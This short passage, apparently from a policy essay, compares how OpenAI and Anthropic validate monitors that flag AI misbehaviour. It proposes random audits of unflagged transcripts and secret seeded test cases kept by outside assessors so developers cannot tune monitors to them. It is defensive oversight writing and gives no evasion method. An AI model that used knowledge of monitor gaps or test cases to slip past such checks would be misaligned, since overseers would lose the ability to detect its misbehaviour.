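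OpenAI and Anthropic have published results from several of the same validation steps, but for different monitors and in different forms. OpenAI has given alert counts, while Anthropic has given error rates and the results of a silent run and a back-test. Neither set of results includes a random audit of unflagged transcripts, which would put an upper bound on how much misbehaviour each monitor could be missing. Even a loose bound would be informative if the company also published the sample size.

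Outside assessors such as METR and Apollo Research have supplied test cases. They could also draw the audit samples and keep their own seeded test cases secret, so that developers can't tune a monitor to them. The FDA is considering a similar role for independent organisations in medicine. Arnold & Porter report that such organisations might maintain test data, run parts of an assessment or provide the experts who judge difficult cases.
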